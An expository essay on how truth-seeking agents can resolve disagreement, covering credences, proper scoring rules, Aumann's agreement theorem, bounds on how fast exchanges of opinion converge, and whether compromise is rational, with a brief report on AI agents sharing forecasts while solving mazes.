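# Debate and Third-Party Adjudication Between Truth-Seeking Agents

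## What a truth-seeking agent is and who can settle a dispute

Debate and adjudication are two ways of handling a disagreement that ordinary conversation has not resolved. In a debate, each side argues its case, usually before someone who will choose between them; in adjudication, a third party hears the sides and rules. Much of what lawyers and economists have written about both concerns parties who want different things, such as money or an acquittal. Philosophers and game theorists have also studied people who all want accurate beliefs but still disagree.

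Ann and Bob, analysts at a publishing house, are such a pair. They disagree about whether a novelist will ever finish a popular series. Ann puts the probability at 0.1, Bob at 0.75. They argue late into the night and each lays out all the evidence, but by morning neither has changed their estimate. The case is slightly adapted from one about two friends in *The theory of games as a tool for the social epistemologist* (Zollman, 2019).

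They have four options. They can compromise, perhaps on the average of 0.425. They can investigate further, with one calling the novelist's agent while the other works out how many pages the novelist has finished each year. They can keep arguing, hoping that a reason neither has mentioned comes up. Or they can take the question to Carole, their head of department, who knows nothing about the novelist and must decide from what they tell her.

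Whether Ann and Bob have to do any of this depends on whether someone must act on the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018) separates disputes over belief from disputes over action, because a person can suspend judgment about a claim but can't avoid choosing whether to act. Ann and Bob may leave the question of the novelist open for years. But if the house must decide this week whether to pay him an advance, putting off the decision amounts to not paying. Zollman distinguishes three questions: what Ann and Bob should each believe, what Carole should believe when two experts differ, and what the pair should do when they have to act together. Carole can order the advance even if neither analyst changes their mind.

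### Credences, evidence and common knowledge

A credence is the probability an agent gives to a claim, from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). In what follows, two agents disagree about a claim whenever their credences in it differ, even if both would call it likely.

An agent's prior is the credence it holds before taking some evidence into account, and its posterior is the credence it holds afterwards. Conditionalization, the standard rule for updating from prior to posterior, is simplest to apply to odds. Ann's 0.1 is odds of 1 to 9, and Bob's 0.75 is odds of 3 to 1. Suppose they learn that the novelist has rented a cottage to write in, and both think this three times as likely if he is going to finish as if he is not. Each then multiplies their odds by three, which takes Ann to 3 to 9, a credence of 0.25, and Bob to 9 to 1, a credence of 0.9. Both have responded correctly to the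 same news, but the gap between them is still 0.65. One shared fact, or a few, can therefore leave two reasonable people as far apart as before. More evidence would eventually close the gap. Six independent findings of that strength in total would take Ann to about 0.99 and Bob higher still.

Ann and Bob disagree in this example because they started with different priors. Much of the theory rules this out by assuming a common prior, meaning that the agents would hold the same credences if they had the same evidence. Any disagreement must then come from a difference in evidence. Philosophers dispute whether rational people must share a prior. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) contrasts the Uniqueness Thesis, on which a body of evidence supports exactly one rational credence in a claim, with permissivism, on which it can support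 several. If Ann and Bob still disagree after pooling everything they know, permissivism allows that both are rational, while the Uniqueness Thesis does not.

Agents also hold beliefs about each other's beliefs. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. This requires much more than everyone knowing the fact. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001), every student in a class knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think no one else knows until one of them mentions it aloud.

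An old puzzle in the same entry shows that the difference has practical effects. Two diners at a picnic have barbecue sauce on their faces, and each can see the other's face but not her own. The cook announces that at least one person is messy and says he will keep ringing a bell until everyone who is messy has wiped her face. At the first ring, nobody moves. Each diner then reasons that if her own face were clean, the other would have seen no sauce and wiped her own face at the first ring. At the second ring, both wipe their faces. Both could already see that someone was messy, but the cook's announcement made this common knowledge, so each diner's failure to act became evidence for the other. In *Agreeing to disagree*, Aumann (1976) used the concept to prove that two people with a common prior cannot hold different posteriors for a claim once those posteriors are common knowledge. Ann and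 Bob can keep disagreeing because Zollman lets one of the theorem's conditions, such as the common prior, fail.

How much Bob's opinion should trouble Ann also depends on how good a judge she thinks he is, and she may think him her equal in either of two senses. She may think he is as likely as she is to get a question right, yet be confident that if they disagreed on it, he would be the one who was wrong. Or she may think that if they disagreed, each would be equally likely to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example of the second view, in which two students know that when their homework answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time and both have been wrong the other 20%. Only the second view gives Ann an obvious reason to change her estimate when she hears Bob's.

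### Measuring accuracy

A truth-seeking agent has a payoff that depends only on how accurate beliefs are. Making this exact requires a scoring rule, which grades a credence once the truth is known. The obvious candidate, which the philosopher Alvin Goldman advocated, grades a credence by its distance from the truth. A credence of c scores −(1 − c) if the claim is true and −c if the claim is false. Higher is better, and a perfect score is zero.

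Plain distance has a serious fault. Zollman considers someone who thinks a coin has a 0.51 chance of landing heads, and asks what score she should expect from various credences. Her own credence of 0.51 falls short by 0.49 if the coin lands heads and by 0.51 if it lands tails, so she expects

0.51 × (−0.49) + 0.49 × (−0.51) = −0.4998.

If she were certain of heads, she would score 0 with probability 0.51 and −1 with probability 0.49, for an expected score of −0.49. She would therefore expect to do better by being certain, although she has no evidence for certainty. The rule pushes anyone with a credence above one half towards 1 and anyone below it towards 0.

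The Brier score removes the fault by squaring the distance: −(1 − c)² if the claim is true and −c² if it is false. The same person now expects −0.2499 from her credence of 0.51 and still −0.49 from certainty. The result is general. An agent with credence c who considers adopting some other credence x expects a Brier score of

−c(1 − c) − (x − c)².

The first term is the same for every x, and the second is a penalty that is zero only when x equals c. So someone with credence c expects c to score better than any other credence. A rule with this property is a proper scoring rule. Someone paid in proportion to a proper score maximizes her expected earnings by reporting her actual credence. If the payment were based on plain distance instead, the woman with the coin would expect to earn more by announcing that she was certain.

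The philosopher James Joyce has argued that any acceptable measure of accuracy must be proper. Under an improper measure, someone with coherent credences could expect different credences to be at least as accurate as her own, and could switch to them without learning anything. Yet Joyce holds that for any coherent credence, there is evidence that makes it the only rational one. Alan Hájek has criticized this argument. Graham Oddie makes a different objection, that measures like the Brier score ignore how close a false answer is to the truth. For example, the flag of Suriname has one star. Someone certain that it has two gets a worse Brier score than someone who divides her confidence equally between two and three, even though two is closer to the truth. Oddie's objection has little force for a single yes-or-no claim like the one about the novelist, since there is only one way to be wrong.

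### What the parties care about

On the Brier score, Ann expects her own credence to earn −0.09 and Bob's to earn −0.5125. Bob expects his own to earn −0.1875 and Ann's to earn −0.61. Each expects the other's credence to score worse by 0.4225, the square of the difference between their credences.

If Ann cares only about her own accuracy, these figures give her no reason to change her mind, and Bob's error doesn't matter to her, though she may still want to hear his evidence. If she cares about everyone's accuracy, his error does matter, and she adds Bob's expected accuracy to her own, calculating both from her own credence. Zollman defends this method against Sarah Moss, whose account of compromise scores each person's belief from that person's own point of view. He argues that when people are asked about a politician's growth forecast, they say how good they think it is, not how good the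 politician thinks it is. Two people who care equally about the accuracy of both can therefore rank the outcomes differently, and Zollman shows that this is enough to put Ann and Bob in a prisoner's dilemma over whether to compromise.

The payoff of a debater who cares about winning, by contrast, depends on the ruling. If Ann gets a bonus whenever Carole refuses the advance, a fact in the novelist's favour works against Ann, however much it would improve Carole's beliefs. Sevier (2020), in *A [Relational] Theory of Procedure*, describes an early experiment by Allan Lind, John Thibaut and Laurens Walker in which participants gathered facts about a case and passed them to a court, some as advocates for a client and others as neutral investigators. The two groups searched about equally diligently, but the advocates passed on almost none of the facts that hurt their client, while the investigators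 reported favourable and unfavourable findings at nearly the same rate.

### Equilibrium and three small games

What one party should do often depends on what the other will do. In such cases, game theorists look for an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no party can gain by changing only its own. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. Three games, each with two players who choose between two moves, show the main possibilities. In each cell of the tables, the first number is the payoff to the player who chooses the row, and the second to the player who chooses the column.

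In the prisoner's dilemma, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each the same bargain. If only one confesses, he goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, both get token sentences. Staying silent counts as cooperating with the accomplice, and confessing counts as defecting.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
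|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, although both would prefer mutual cooperation. A promise to cooperate does not help unless something enforces it, because each player does better by breaking it. This can happen even when the players are not selfish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* points out that the payoffs can stand for any goals, and that people who rationally pursue their goals individually may all do worse by those goals.

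The stag hunt changes the payoffs so that cooperation can sustain itself. Two hunters can bring down a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone.

| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now there are two equilibria, both hunting stag and both hunting hare. Everyone prefers the first, but each hunter may doubt that the other will hunt stag. A hunter who thinks the other is equally likely to do either expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. Game theorists therefore call the hare equilibrium risk-dominant. Hunting stag is the better choice only for a hunter who is more than 75% sure that the other will do the same. Reliable assurance would solve this problem, though it would not solve the prisoner's dilemma.

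In a pure coordination game the players' interests coincide completely, and their only difficulty is to settle on the same solution. The economist Thomas Schelling imagined a couple who lose each other in a department store and must each guess where the other will look. With two floors the game is:

| | First floor | Second floor |
|---|---|---|
| **First floor** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Second floor** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

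The two can choose either floor, as long as they choose the same one. But each has reason to go to the first floor only if the other will go there, and the other will go there only if she expects him to, so this reasoning about each other's expectations has no natural end. Common knowledge of a plan ends the regress. Coordination can also mean doing different things, as when two investigators want to cover two leads and would waste time following the same one.

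### Judge, mediator and investigator

Carole could help Ann and Bob in more than one way. As Sevier explains, the psychologist Thibaut and the law professor Walker distinguished two kinds of control in 1978. Decision control is power over the outcome of a dispute, and process control is power over which information comes to light and reaches the person deciding.

A judge, who may be an officer of the state or a private arbitrator chosen by the parties, has decision control. She hears the case, and her ruling binds the parties whether or not it persuades them. A mediator helps the parties reach their own decision. An investigator has process control. She gathers information and may then hand her findings to somebody else. Carole is investigating if she telephones the novelist's agent, mediating if she suggests that Ann and Bob both adopt 0.4, and judging if she signs or refuses the cheque.

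*Mediation, arbitration and negotiation* examines in theory how much the power to bind adds. It compares three procedures in a standard model of parties with partly opposed interests: direct talk, a neutral party's recommendation that the parties may ignore, and a recommendation they have committed to obey. The best mediator and the best arbitrator both hold back some of what the parties tell them, and the mediator should also add random noise to the recommendation. Direct talk does as well as mediation only when the conflict between the parties is low, which suggests that a mediator who merely carries messages has little to offer two people whose aims are nearly the same.

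Actual procedures combine the roles differently. In the inquisitorial procedure, typical of continental Europe, the tribunal both gathers the evidence and rules on it. In the adversarial procedure of England and the United States, the tribunal rules, but the parties do most of the investigating and choose what to present. Thibaut and Walker recommended the inquisitorial procedure for what they called cognitive conflicts, disputes in which everyone gains from the right answer, with science as the model case. They recommended the adversarial procedure for conflicts of interest, in which they included all litigation. Sevier found in experiments that the public regards a "whodunit" murder case as mainly a question of truth, and so doubts that all litigation belongs in that category.

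The case for having one neutral person both investigate and judge is also weaker than the experiment with the advocates suggests. In another study by Thibaut and colleagues, the outcomes of similar earlier cases biased decision makers who used an inquisitorial procedure, but not those who heard opposing advocates. An investigator who will also be the judge may settle on an answer early and interpret the remaining evidence to fit it. Under Thibaut and Walker's classification, Ann and Bob are in a cognitive conflict, so Carole should take over the inquiry herself. But the main reason for taking the inquiry away from the parties is that advocates conceal evidence that hurts their case, and two analysts who want Carole to get the answer right have much less reason to do that.

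## Reaching agreement by exchanging opinions

Ann and Bob traded reasons all night without changing each other's minds. Suppose they had traded only credences instead. Ann says 0.1, Bob says 0.75, each revises in response to the other's number, and they repeat the exchange. If they have a common prior and conditionalize correctly, this is enough to bring them to the same credence, even though neither ever learns what the other has seen.

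### Why the posteriors must be equal

Aumann proved that if two people start from a common prior and conditionalize on different evidence, their posteriors must be equal once those posteriors are common knowledge. Neither needs to know what the other has observed, but each must know what the other would have believed after observing something else, since otherwise they could learn nothing from the other's posterior. Aumann argues that this requirement does not make the theorem less general, because a full description of the world includes who has observed what.

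The proof uses an imaginary eavesdropper who shares Ann and Bob's prior and knows only what is common knowledge between them. Suppose it is common knowledge that Ann's posterior is 0.3. The eavesdropper doesn't know what Ann has seen, but her posterior is 0.3 in every case he considers possible. His own credence is a weighted average of her posteriors in those cases, so it is also 0.3. By the same argument his credence equals Bob's, so Ann's and Bob's are the same. The argument fails without a common prior, because it would then need two eavesdroppers, one with each prior, and their credences could differ.

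Aumann illustrates the result with a coin of unknown bias, with every bias equally likely. Two people each toss it once in private, and one gets heads and the other tails. Their credences that the next toss will be heads are 2/3 and 1/3. When they announce these, each can infer the other's toss, and both move to 1/2. But someone who got three heads in four tosses would also have a credence of 2/3, and someone who got one head in four would have a credence of 1/3. If neither knows how often the other has tossed the coin, each may reasonably give more weight to their own tosses, and their credences may still differ after one exchange. They then have to announce their revised credences and revise again.

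### From announcement to agreement

Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (1982), in *We Can't Disagree Forever*, proved that this back and forth always ends in agreement after finitely many steps, given a common prior and a finite number of possible states of the world. For example, suppose there are nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9, and a claim that is true only in states 3 and 4. From her evidence, Ann learns which of the groups {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9} contains the true state. Bob learns from his which of {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9} contains it. The true state is 1, so the claim is false. Ann knows only that the state is 1, 2 or 3, and the claim is true in one of those three. Bob knows only that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and the claim is true in two of those four.

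| Speaker | Credence announced | States it publicly rules out | States still publicly open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/3 | 7, 8, 9 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5, 6 | 1 to 4 |
| Ann | 1/3 | 4 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | none | 1 to 3 |

Ann would have opened with 0 in states 7 to 9 and with 1/3 in states 1 to 6, so her opening of 1/3 leaves six possible states. Bob would have answered 0 in state 5 or 6, so his answer of 1/2 leaves states 1 to 4. In state 4, Ann would next have announced 1, because her own evidence would have left 4, 5 and 6, and Bob's answer would have eliminated 5 and 6. She says 1/3 again, so Bob eliminates state 4 and changes his answer to 1/3.

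Ann and Bob each knew the other's credence before anyone spoke, because Bob starts at 1/2 in states 1, 2 and 3, the only states Ann considers possible, and Ann starts at 1/3 in all four states that Bob considers possible. They could still disagree because their credences were not common knowledge. Bob could not exclude state 4, and in state 4 Ann would not have known whether he was at 1/2 or at 0. Neither learned anything new about the state from the opening announcements, but, like the cook's announcement at the picnic, these made Ann's subsequent failure to change her mind informative.

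The numbers alone are not a reliable sign that Ann was being stubborn. For any number of steps, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis could construct a case in which two rational people repeat the same conflicting credences until the last step and then agree. Four decades later, in *Rational Dialogues* (2023), they proved that almost any finite sequence of announcements could be the start of a conversation between two rational people with a common prior. The only exceptions are sequences in which one person announces 0 or 1 and the other doesn't immediately agree. In one of their examples, both people say 1/4 twice and then both say 3/4. A transcript of credences is therefore poor evidence that either person is unreasonable, and equally poor evidence that they are the kind of agents the theorem describes.

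### How long it takes and what it costs

A process that always ends might still take longer than a lifetime. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson suspected that this was why honest people go on disagreeing, and then proved that it was not. Aaronson (2005), in *The Complexity of Agreement*, showed that two agents with a common prior who take turns announcing their credences will be within ε of each other, with probability at least 1 − δ, after at most

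1/(δε²)

messages. To come within 0.25 of each other with probability 0.75, they need at most 64 messages. To come within 0.1 with probability 0.95, they need at most 2,000.

The proof tracks the average of the square of a credence, taken over all the ways the evidence could have turned out. This average rises as the credence comes to reflect more evidence. Someone with no evidence stays at the prior p in every case, and her average square is p². Someone who always learns the truth is at 1 with probability p and at 0 otherwise, and her average square is p. (Her expected Brier score is this same average minus p, so the two rise together.)

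When Ann announces a credence, Bob combines it with his own evidence. Over all the cases in which she would have announced that number, his new credence averages to hers, so the average square of his credence exceeds the average square of hers by the average squared gap between them. As long as they are more than ε apart with probability at least δ, each message therefore raises the average square by more than δε². The average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages, however much Ann and Bob know. Aaronson gets a bound of the same order, with a much larger constant, when they don't state exact numbers and each says only whether their credence is well above, well below or close to that of an eavesdropper who hears only their messages.

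In Aaronson's example, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of arriving by 2050, and Alice replies that she gives them 90%. The step about averages implies that a rational Alice with the same prior as Bob should expect him to end up, on average, at 90%. He may have evidence that takes him to 85% or 95%, but she can't predict whether he will end up above or below 90%. This is odd because most people in Alice's place would hope to pull Bob up to only 10% or 15%.

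Agents may need only a short conversation to agree, but working out what to say can take a lot of computation. If the relevant knowledge comes to n yes-or-no facts, there are 2ⁿ possible states, and exact updating requires calculating over all of them. Aaronson instead has the agents estimate their credences by sampling states, and add random noise to their messages so that small errors in the estimates don't matter. An observer with unlimited computing power could not tell such agents from perfect reasoners. The number of samples does not depend on n, but it grows exponentially in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals 262,144 when δ and ε are both 1/4. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is impractical. The probability of success is also calculated from the agents' shared prior, so if that prior is badly wrong, the bound does not guarantee how often they will actually agree.

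### Agreement without accuracy

People can agree after exchanging opinions without learning anything from each other. For example, suppose two fair coins are tossed, Ann sees one and Bob sees the other, and they consider the claim that the coins match. Each gives the claim probability 1/2, whatever their own coin shows. Announcing these probabilities tells neither of them anything new, so the exchange stops immediately. If each had said "heads" or "tails" instead, both would have known whether the coins matched.

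Such cases are rare in a precise sense. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if the prior is picked at random, then with probability 1 a single exchange of credences does as well as pooling all the evidence. Suppose each coin lands heads with probability 0.51. Ann now says 0.51 if she has seen heads and 0.49 if she has seen tails, so Bob can infer her coin from her credence. A review of the paper on the forum LessWrong, also titled *We Can't Disagree Forever*, makes the same point with slightly loaded dice. But this relies on Ann stating her credence precisely and on Bob knowing exactly what each number would mean. If they round to the nearest tenth, Ann says 0.5 either way, and Bob can't tell which side she saw, just as with fair coins.

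The same review gives an example in which two people who already agree still gain by talking. A coin lands on its favoured side 90% of the time, and is equally likely to favour heads or tails. Someone flips it twice. Abigail and Benjamin each see one randomly chosen flip, and neither knows which flip the other saw. Both see heads, so both are 90% confident that the coin favours heads. When Abigail tells Benjamin this, his confidence rises to about 94%, because she may have seen the other flip. If they shared everything they knew, they would end at 90% if they had seen the same flip, or 99% if they had seen different ones.

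*Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner, 2021) rules out cases like the fair coins by requiring that Ann's and Bob's evidence be substitutes. This means that Ann's evidence improves the expected Brier score no more for someone who already has Bob's than for someone who doesn't. In the extreme case, Ann and Bob have read the same report, so Ann's evidence brings no improvement to someone who has Bob's. The fair coins are complements, the opposite of substitutes, because seeing Ann's coin alone doesn't improve the expected score, but seeing it after Bob's improves the score by 1/4. The condition must hold at every point that a conversation could reach, not only at the start.

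Under this condition, any conversation that brings Ann and Bob's credences close together also brings them close to the credence they would hold after pooling everything they know. If the average squared gap between them is at most 4ε, then each one's average squared distance from the pooled credence is at most 10ε^(1/3). The cube root makes this guarantee weak at ordinary levels of agreement. With a typical gap of 0.1, the bound exceeds 1 and so rules nothing out. The gap has to fall below about 0.008 before the bound beats what Ann could guarantee by always answering 1/2. The theorem is more useful for identifying what to check, which is whether the condition holds. If Ann knows how many pages the novelist has written and Bob knows how many the plot still needs, neither number means much without the other, so they should exchange the numbers themselves.

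Even the pooled credence can be far from the truth. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring's survey *Agreeing to Disagree* (1997), two scientists give a hypothesis a probability of 75%, run different experiments and announce updated probabilities of 86% and 71%. After further announcements they settle on 78%, the probability their combined results support. The hypothesis is false, so they end up further from the truth than they started, because their evidence happened to be misleading. No way of exchanging opinions protects against misleading evidence.

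### Calibration in place of a common prior

Nobody can inspect two people's priors to see whether they match. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) replaces the common prior with a condition on the parties' track records. In its example, a doctor works with a predictive model that has learned from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that never reach the data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Each day, the two take turns giving a probability for a new patient until they are within ε of each other, and then they learn the outcome.

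A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives a probability of 0.6 happen 60% of the time. Conversation calibration requires this to hold in every round for each pair of forecasts the two parties might give. For example, on the days when the doctor said 0.75 and the model replied 0.6, the event must happen 60% of the time. If both parties meet this condition, then over a long enough run they come within ε of each other on a share 1 − δ of days, after at most 1/(δε²) rounds. This is Aaronson's bound without the common prior, and the proof is similar. On the days in the example, the model's 0.6 beats the doctor's 0.75 by an average of 0.15², or 0.0225, on the Brier score. Each round of substantial disagreement improves accuracy in this way, and the total possible improvement is limited, so there can only be a limited number of such rounds.

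Perfect reasoners with a correct common prior meet the condition, so the result covers them as a special case. Much simpler forecasters can also meet it, because it conditions on only two numbers at a time rather than the whole conversation. Collina and colleagues give an efficient procedure for turning any predictive model into one that approximately satisfies the condition. The bound becomes d/(δε²) for forecasts of d quantities at once, and 2n/(δε²) for n parties.

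Unlike a common prior, this condition can be tested. If Ann and Bob round their credences to the nearest tenth, each round has 121 possible pairs of credences to check, and a publishing house with a long history of late manuscripts might have enough records to check many of them. But the guarantee holds only over the long run, not for any single novelist, and it doesn't apply where outcomes are never observed.

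Calibration does not solve the problem of the two coins either, since Ann and Bob can say 1/2 every day and be perfectly calibrated. In a follow-up, *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ask when exchanging forecasts also pools the evidence. They consider a class of formulas that use both parties' evidence, and require that whenever a formula in the class beats a constant guess, some formula using only Ann's evidence or only Bob's also beats it, at least slightly. With this and a stronger form of conversation calibration, the final forecasts are in the long run as accurate as the best formula in the class. Weighted sums of the evidence meet the requirement, whatever process generates the data. For the coins, the best weighted sum is the constant 1/2, so Ann and Bob already meet the guarantee by saying 1/2 every day. Collina and colleagues also show that the back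 and forth is necessary, because in some cases no way of combining the two opening forecasts does as well as the best weighted sum.

### Exchanging recommendations

To advise Carole on whether to pay the advance, Ann and Bob might tell each other only "pay" or "refuse". Collina and colleagues show that, under a corresponding calibration condition, two parties who exchange only recommendations need at most 1/(δε) rounds before each considers the other's recommendation within ε of the best. This bound holds however many quantities the decision depends on. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 200 rounds instead of 2,000.

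Agents who exchange recommendations instead of credences can agree faster but on the wrong action. Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026), in *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, construct a case in which a claim starts at 1/2 and three pieces of evidence shift it up or down by 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10. Ann can tell the direction of the largest shift from her own evidence, but the other two depend on combinations of her evidence and Bob's. If they exchange credences, each message adds one shift, until both know all three. If they exchange recommendations, they agree immediately, because every message repeats the direction of the largest shift, which 0.15 can't outweigh. They agree on the wrong action in the quarter of cases where both smaller shifts oppose the largest, since together they come to 0.25.

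Shi and colleagues then tested the idea on pairs of AI agents, each of which could see half the cells of a small maze. The agents exchanged either proposed moves or probabilities for four rounds. Stated probabilities helped no more than moves for three of the four language models, and only slightly more for GPT-4.1-mini. Shi and colleagues next trained a small program on 100 other mazes to correct the stated probabilities using the previous message. This at least doubled each model's average success rate after four rounds.

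Some of that gain had little to do with communicating uncertainty. The mazes ran from the top left to the bottom right, so the correct move was down or right 97% of the time. With GPT-5.4-nano, a crude rule that overrode any preference for up or left did about as well as the trained correction, and with GPT-5 it did slightly worse. The experiment also suggests that exchanging evidence instead of credences helps only when the listener can use the evidence. When GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5.4-nano passed on their full responses, they solved almost no mazes, although GPT-5.4-nano solved more than 85% of them when it had the whole map.

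### Must honest people share a prior?

If conversations need not be long, and calibrated forecasters can agree without perfect rationality, the obvious explanation for persistent disagreement between honest people is that they have different priors. The economist John Harsanyi denied that rational people could have different priors. Aumann reports his view that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

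Aaronson supports this by tracing differences in priors back to their causes. If Ann's prior differs from Bob's, something must have caused the difference, perhaps a kindergarten teacher. Before that, they had the same prior, so the difference comes from experience and the theorem still applies. The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson extend the argument back to conception, when only genes can differ. On this view, Ann should be less confident in an opinion if she knows that with other genes she would hold the opposite one. Honest people should therefore seldom disagree for long, and those who do are probably not being honest with themselves.

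The regress works only if everything that shapes a person's beliefs is evidence she conditionalized on. But a teacher who makes a child cautious may change how the child weighs evidence for the rest of her life without telling her anything about novelists. The child also had no earlier credences about novelists that could have matched Bob's. So the argument does not show that everyone starts from the same prior. The question about the switched babies is harder to dismiss, because it is about what reason Ann has to prefer her prior to Bob's, though a permissivist can reply that she needs none.

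A shared prior also matters less than the dispute suggests. *Inertial Updating with General Information* (2025) describes two policymakers who share a prior over three outcomes and learn from the same scientific panel that the true probabilities are one of two sets. Each adopts the set closer to the prior, but they measure closeness differently and so choose different sets. Conversely, *Conditional Probability Spaces and the Structure of Agreement* (2026) gives an example with four states in which Alice starts out certain that the truth lies in one pair of states, and Bob is certain that it lies in the other pair. When the truth turns out to be in Alice's pair, both assign a probability of 1/2 to each state in that pair, and this is common certainty between them. They agree because they respond to the evidence in the same way.

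Aumann thought his theorem might count against Harsanyi, since people who respect each other's opinions do disagree heartily about probabilities. But he saw another possible explanation. Ann may suspect that Bob has systematic biases like those the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman documented. Even if she doesn't, she may think he might suspect her of them. In either case, their rationality is no longer common knowledge. Suspecting the other person of bias is probably the most common excuse for refusing to change one's mind, and people use it too freely. Aaronson cites a study in which 94% of professors rated themselves better than their average colleague. Ann is justified in discounting Bob's opinion as biased only if she has better grounds for doubting his reasoning than for doubting her own.

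Ann can learn from Bob's opinion even if their priors differ. If she knows that his evidence raised his credence from 0.5 to 0.75, she can infer that this evidence is three times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. She can then multiply her own odds by three, provided his evidence is independent of hers. But Ann and Bob have already shared all their evidence, and his odds are still 27 times hers. If both weighed the evidence in the same way, their prior odds also differed by a factor of 27, and exchanging credences further will not narrow the gap. Whether they should then compromise depends on whose accuracy each cares about.

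## When agents who care only about accuracy will compromise or trade

Neither Ann nor Bob would compromise if each cared only about their own accuracy. Zollman considers a case that looks much more favourable to compromise, in which each wants the sum of their two accuracy scores to be as high as possible. Even then, neither has a reason to compromise.

### A dilemma without selfishness

Suppose Ann and Bob consider both adopting their average credence, 0.425. Ann expects a Brier score of −0.196 from that credence, compared with −0.09 from her own and −0.5125 from Bob's. Each cell of the table gives the pair's total score as Ann expects it, then as Bob expects it.

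| | Bob moves to 0.425 | Bob stays at 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann moves to 0.425** | −0.391, −0.586 | −0.708, −0.481 |
| **Ann stays at 0.1** | −0.286, −0.903 | −0.603, −0.798 |

Ann and Bob would each rather both move than both stay. But Ann expects a better total from staying, whether Bob moves (−0.286 instead of −0.391) or stays (−0.603 instead of −0.708). The same is true for Bob, so they are in a prisoner's dilemma.

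Ann's concern for Bob gives her no reason to move, because her own move does nothing for his accuracy. She expects to lose 0.106 on her own score by moving, and the 0.317 she would gain from the bargain comes entirely from Bob's move. Even if she cared about his accuracy a hundred times as much as her own, she would only be more eager for him to move. Zollman points out that she isn't being selfish if she promises to compromise and then doesn't, because she thinks keeping the promise would make the pair less accurate.

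The table follows from two general propositions. First, both people prefer the average to keeping their own credences, provided each uses a strictly proper scoring rule that is also concave. A rule is concave if the average of two credences always scores at least as well as the average of their two scores. The Brier score meets this condition whichever way the truth turns out. If the novelist finishes, Ann's and Bob's present credences score a total of −0.87, and two credences of 0.425 score −0.66. If he doesn't, the totals are −0.57 and −0.36. The pair gains 0.21 either way, so Ann and Bob can agree that the compromise is an improvement even if they disagree about whether the novelist will finish. Second, under any strictly proper rule, each person expects to do better by keeping their own credence, whatever the other does.

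The case for staying is more robust than the case for compromise. *Kevin Zollman on game theory and epistemology* (2020), a reply to Zollman, extends it to any number of people and to most ways of combining their scores. If everyone, like Ann, rates the group higher whenever they expect their own credence to be more accurate and nothing else has changed, the only equilibrium is for everyone to stay. The case for compromise depends more on how Ann combines the two scores. If she judged the pair by whichever member she expected to be more accurate, compromise would lower her expected score for the pair from −0.09 to −0.196. She would also reject compromise if she gave Bob's accuracy less than a third of the weight she gives her own.

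Compromise can also fail under a rule that isn't concave. Zollman's counterexample uses a rule from the statistician Mark Schervish, which takes the Brier score and deducts a further point for being on the wrong side of 0.5. Suppose two people are at 0.75 and 0.25. The one at 0.75 expects a combined score of −1.625 if both stay and −2 if both move to 0.5, because the rule counts 0.5 as siding against the claim, which she thinks is probably true. The one at 0.25 expects −1.625 if both stay and −1 if both move. A rule like this makes sense when a belief leads to a yes-or-no decision. If the house pays advances only for books it rates above 0.5, a compromise at 0.425 means no advance, which is the outcome Ann wanted.

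### Which compromise, and for how long

The average is one of many joint credences that Ann and Bob would both prefer to keeping their separate ones. On the Brier score, Ann prefers any joint credence between her own and 0.56, and Bob prefers any between 0.29 and his own, so both prefer anything from 0.29 to 0.56. Ann wants a figure near the bottom of that range and Bob wants one near the top, so even if they could trust each other to keep a bargain, they would first have to agree on a figure.

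In 2011, Sarah Moss proposed choosing the joint credence with the highest total expected score, where Ann calculates her expected score from her own credence and Bob calculates his from his own. If both use the Brier score, the answer is 0.425. The rule doesn't determine whether they should adopt a joint credence at all. By the same measure, they do better by keeping their own credences, for a total of −0.28, than by both adopting 0.425, for a total of −0.49. Moss's rule therefore suits a pair who must report a single figure to somebody else, but in Zollman's dilemma the pair are free to go on disagreeing.

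A joint credence also has to remain acceptable to both agents after new evidence arrives. Suppose Ann and Bob settle on 0.425, then learn the news about the novelist's cottage, which triples the odds that he will finish. Updating the joint credence raises it to 0.69, but if each updates separately, the average of their new credences is 0.575. So Ann now wants to reopen the agreement, while Bob wants to keep it.

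Staffel (2014), in *Disagreement and Epistemic Utility-Based Compromise*, examines whether people could avoid this by agreeing beforehand on when to compromise. In her example, two people know that they will learn one more fact before they have to report. One expects the report to be more accurate if they compromise before learning the fact, and the other expects it to be more accurate if they wait. Their total expected accuracy is slightly higher if they compromise first. But once they learn the fact, under Moss's rule they should average their new credences instead. They could promise not to reconsider, as someone might resolve to leave a party after one drink. But the partygoer has reason to distrust her later judgment, whereas these two people will know more later.

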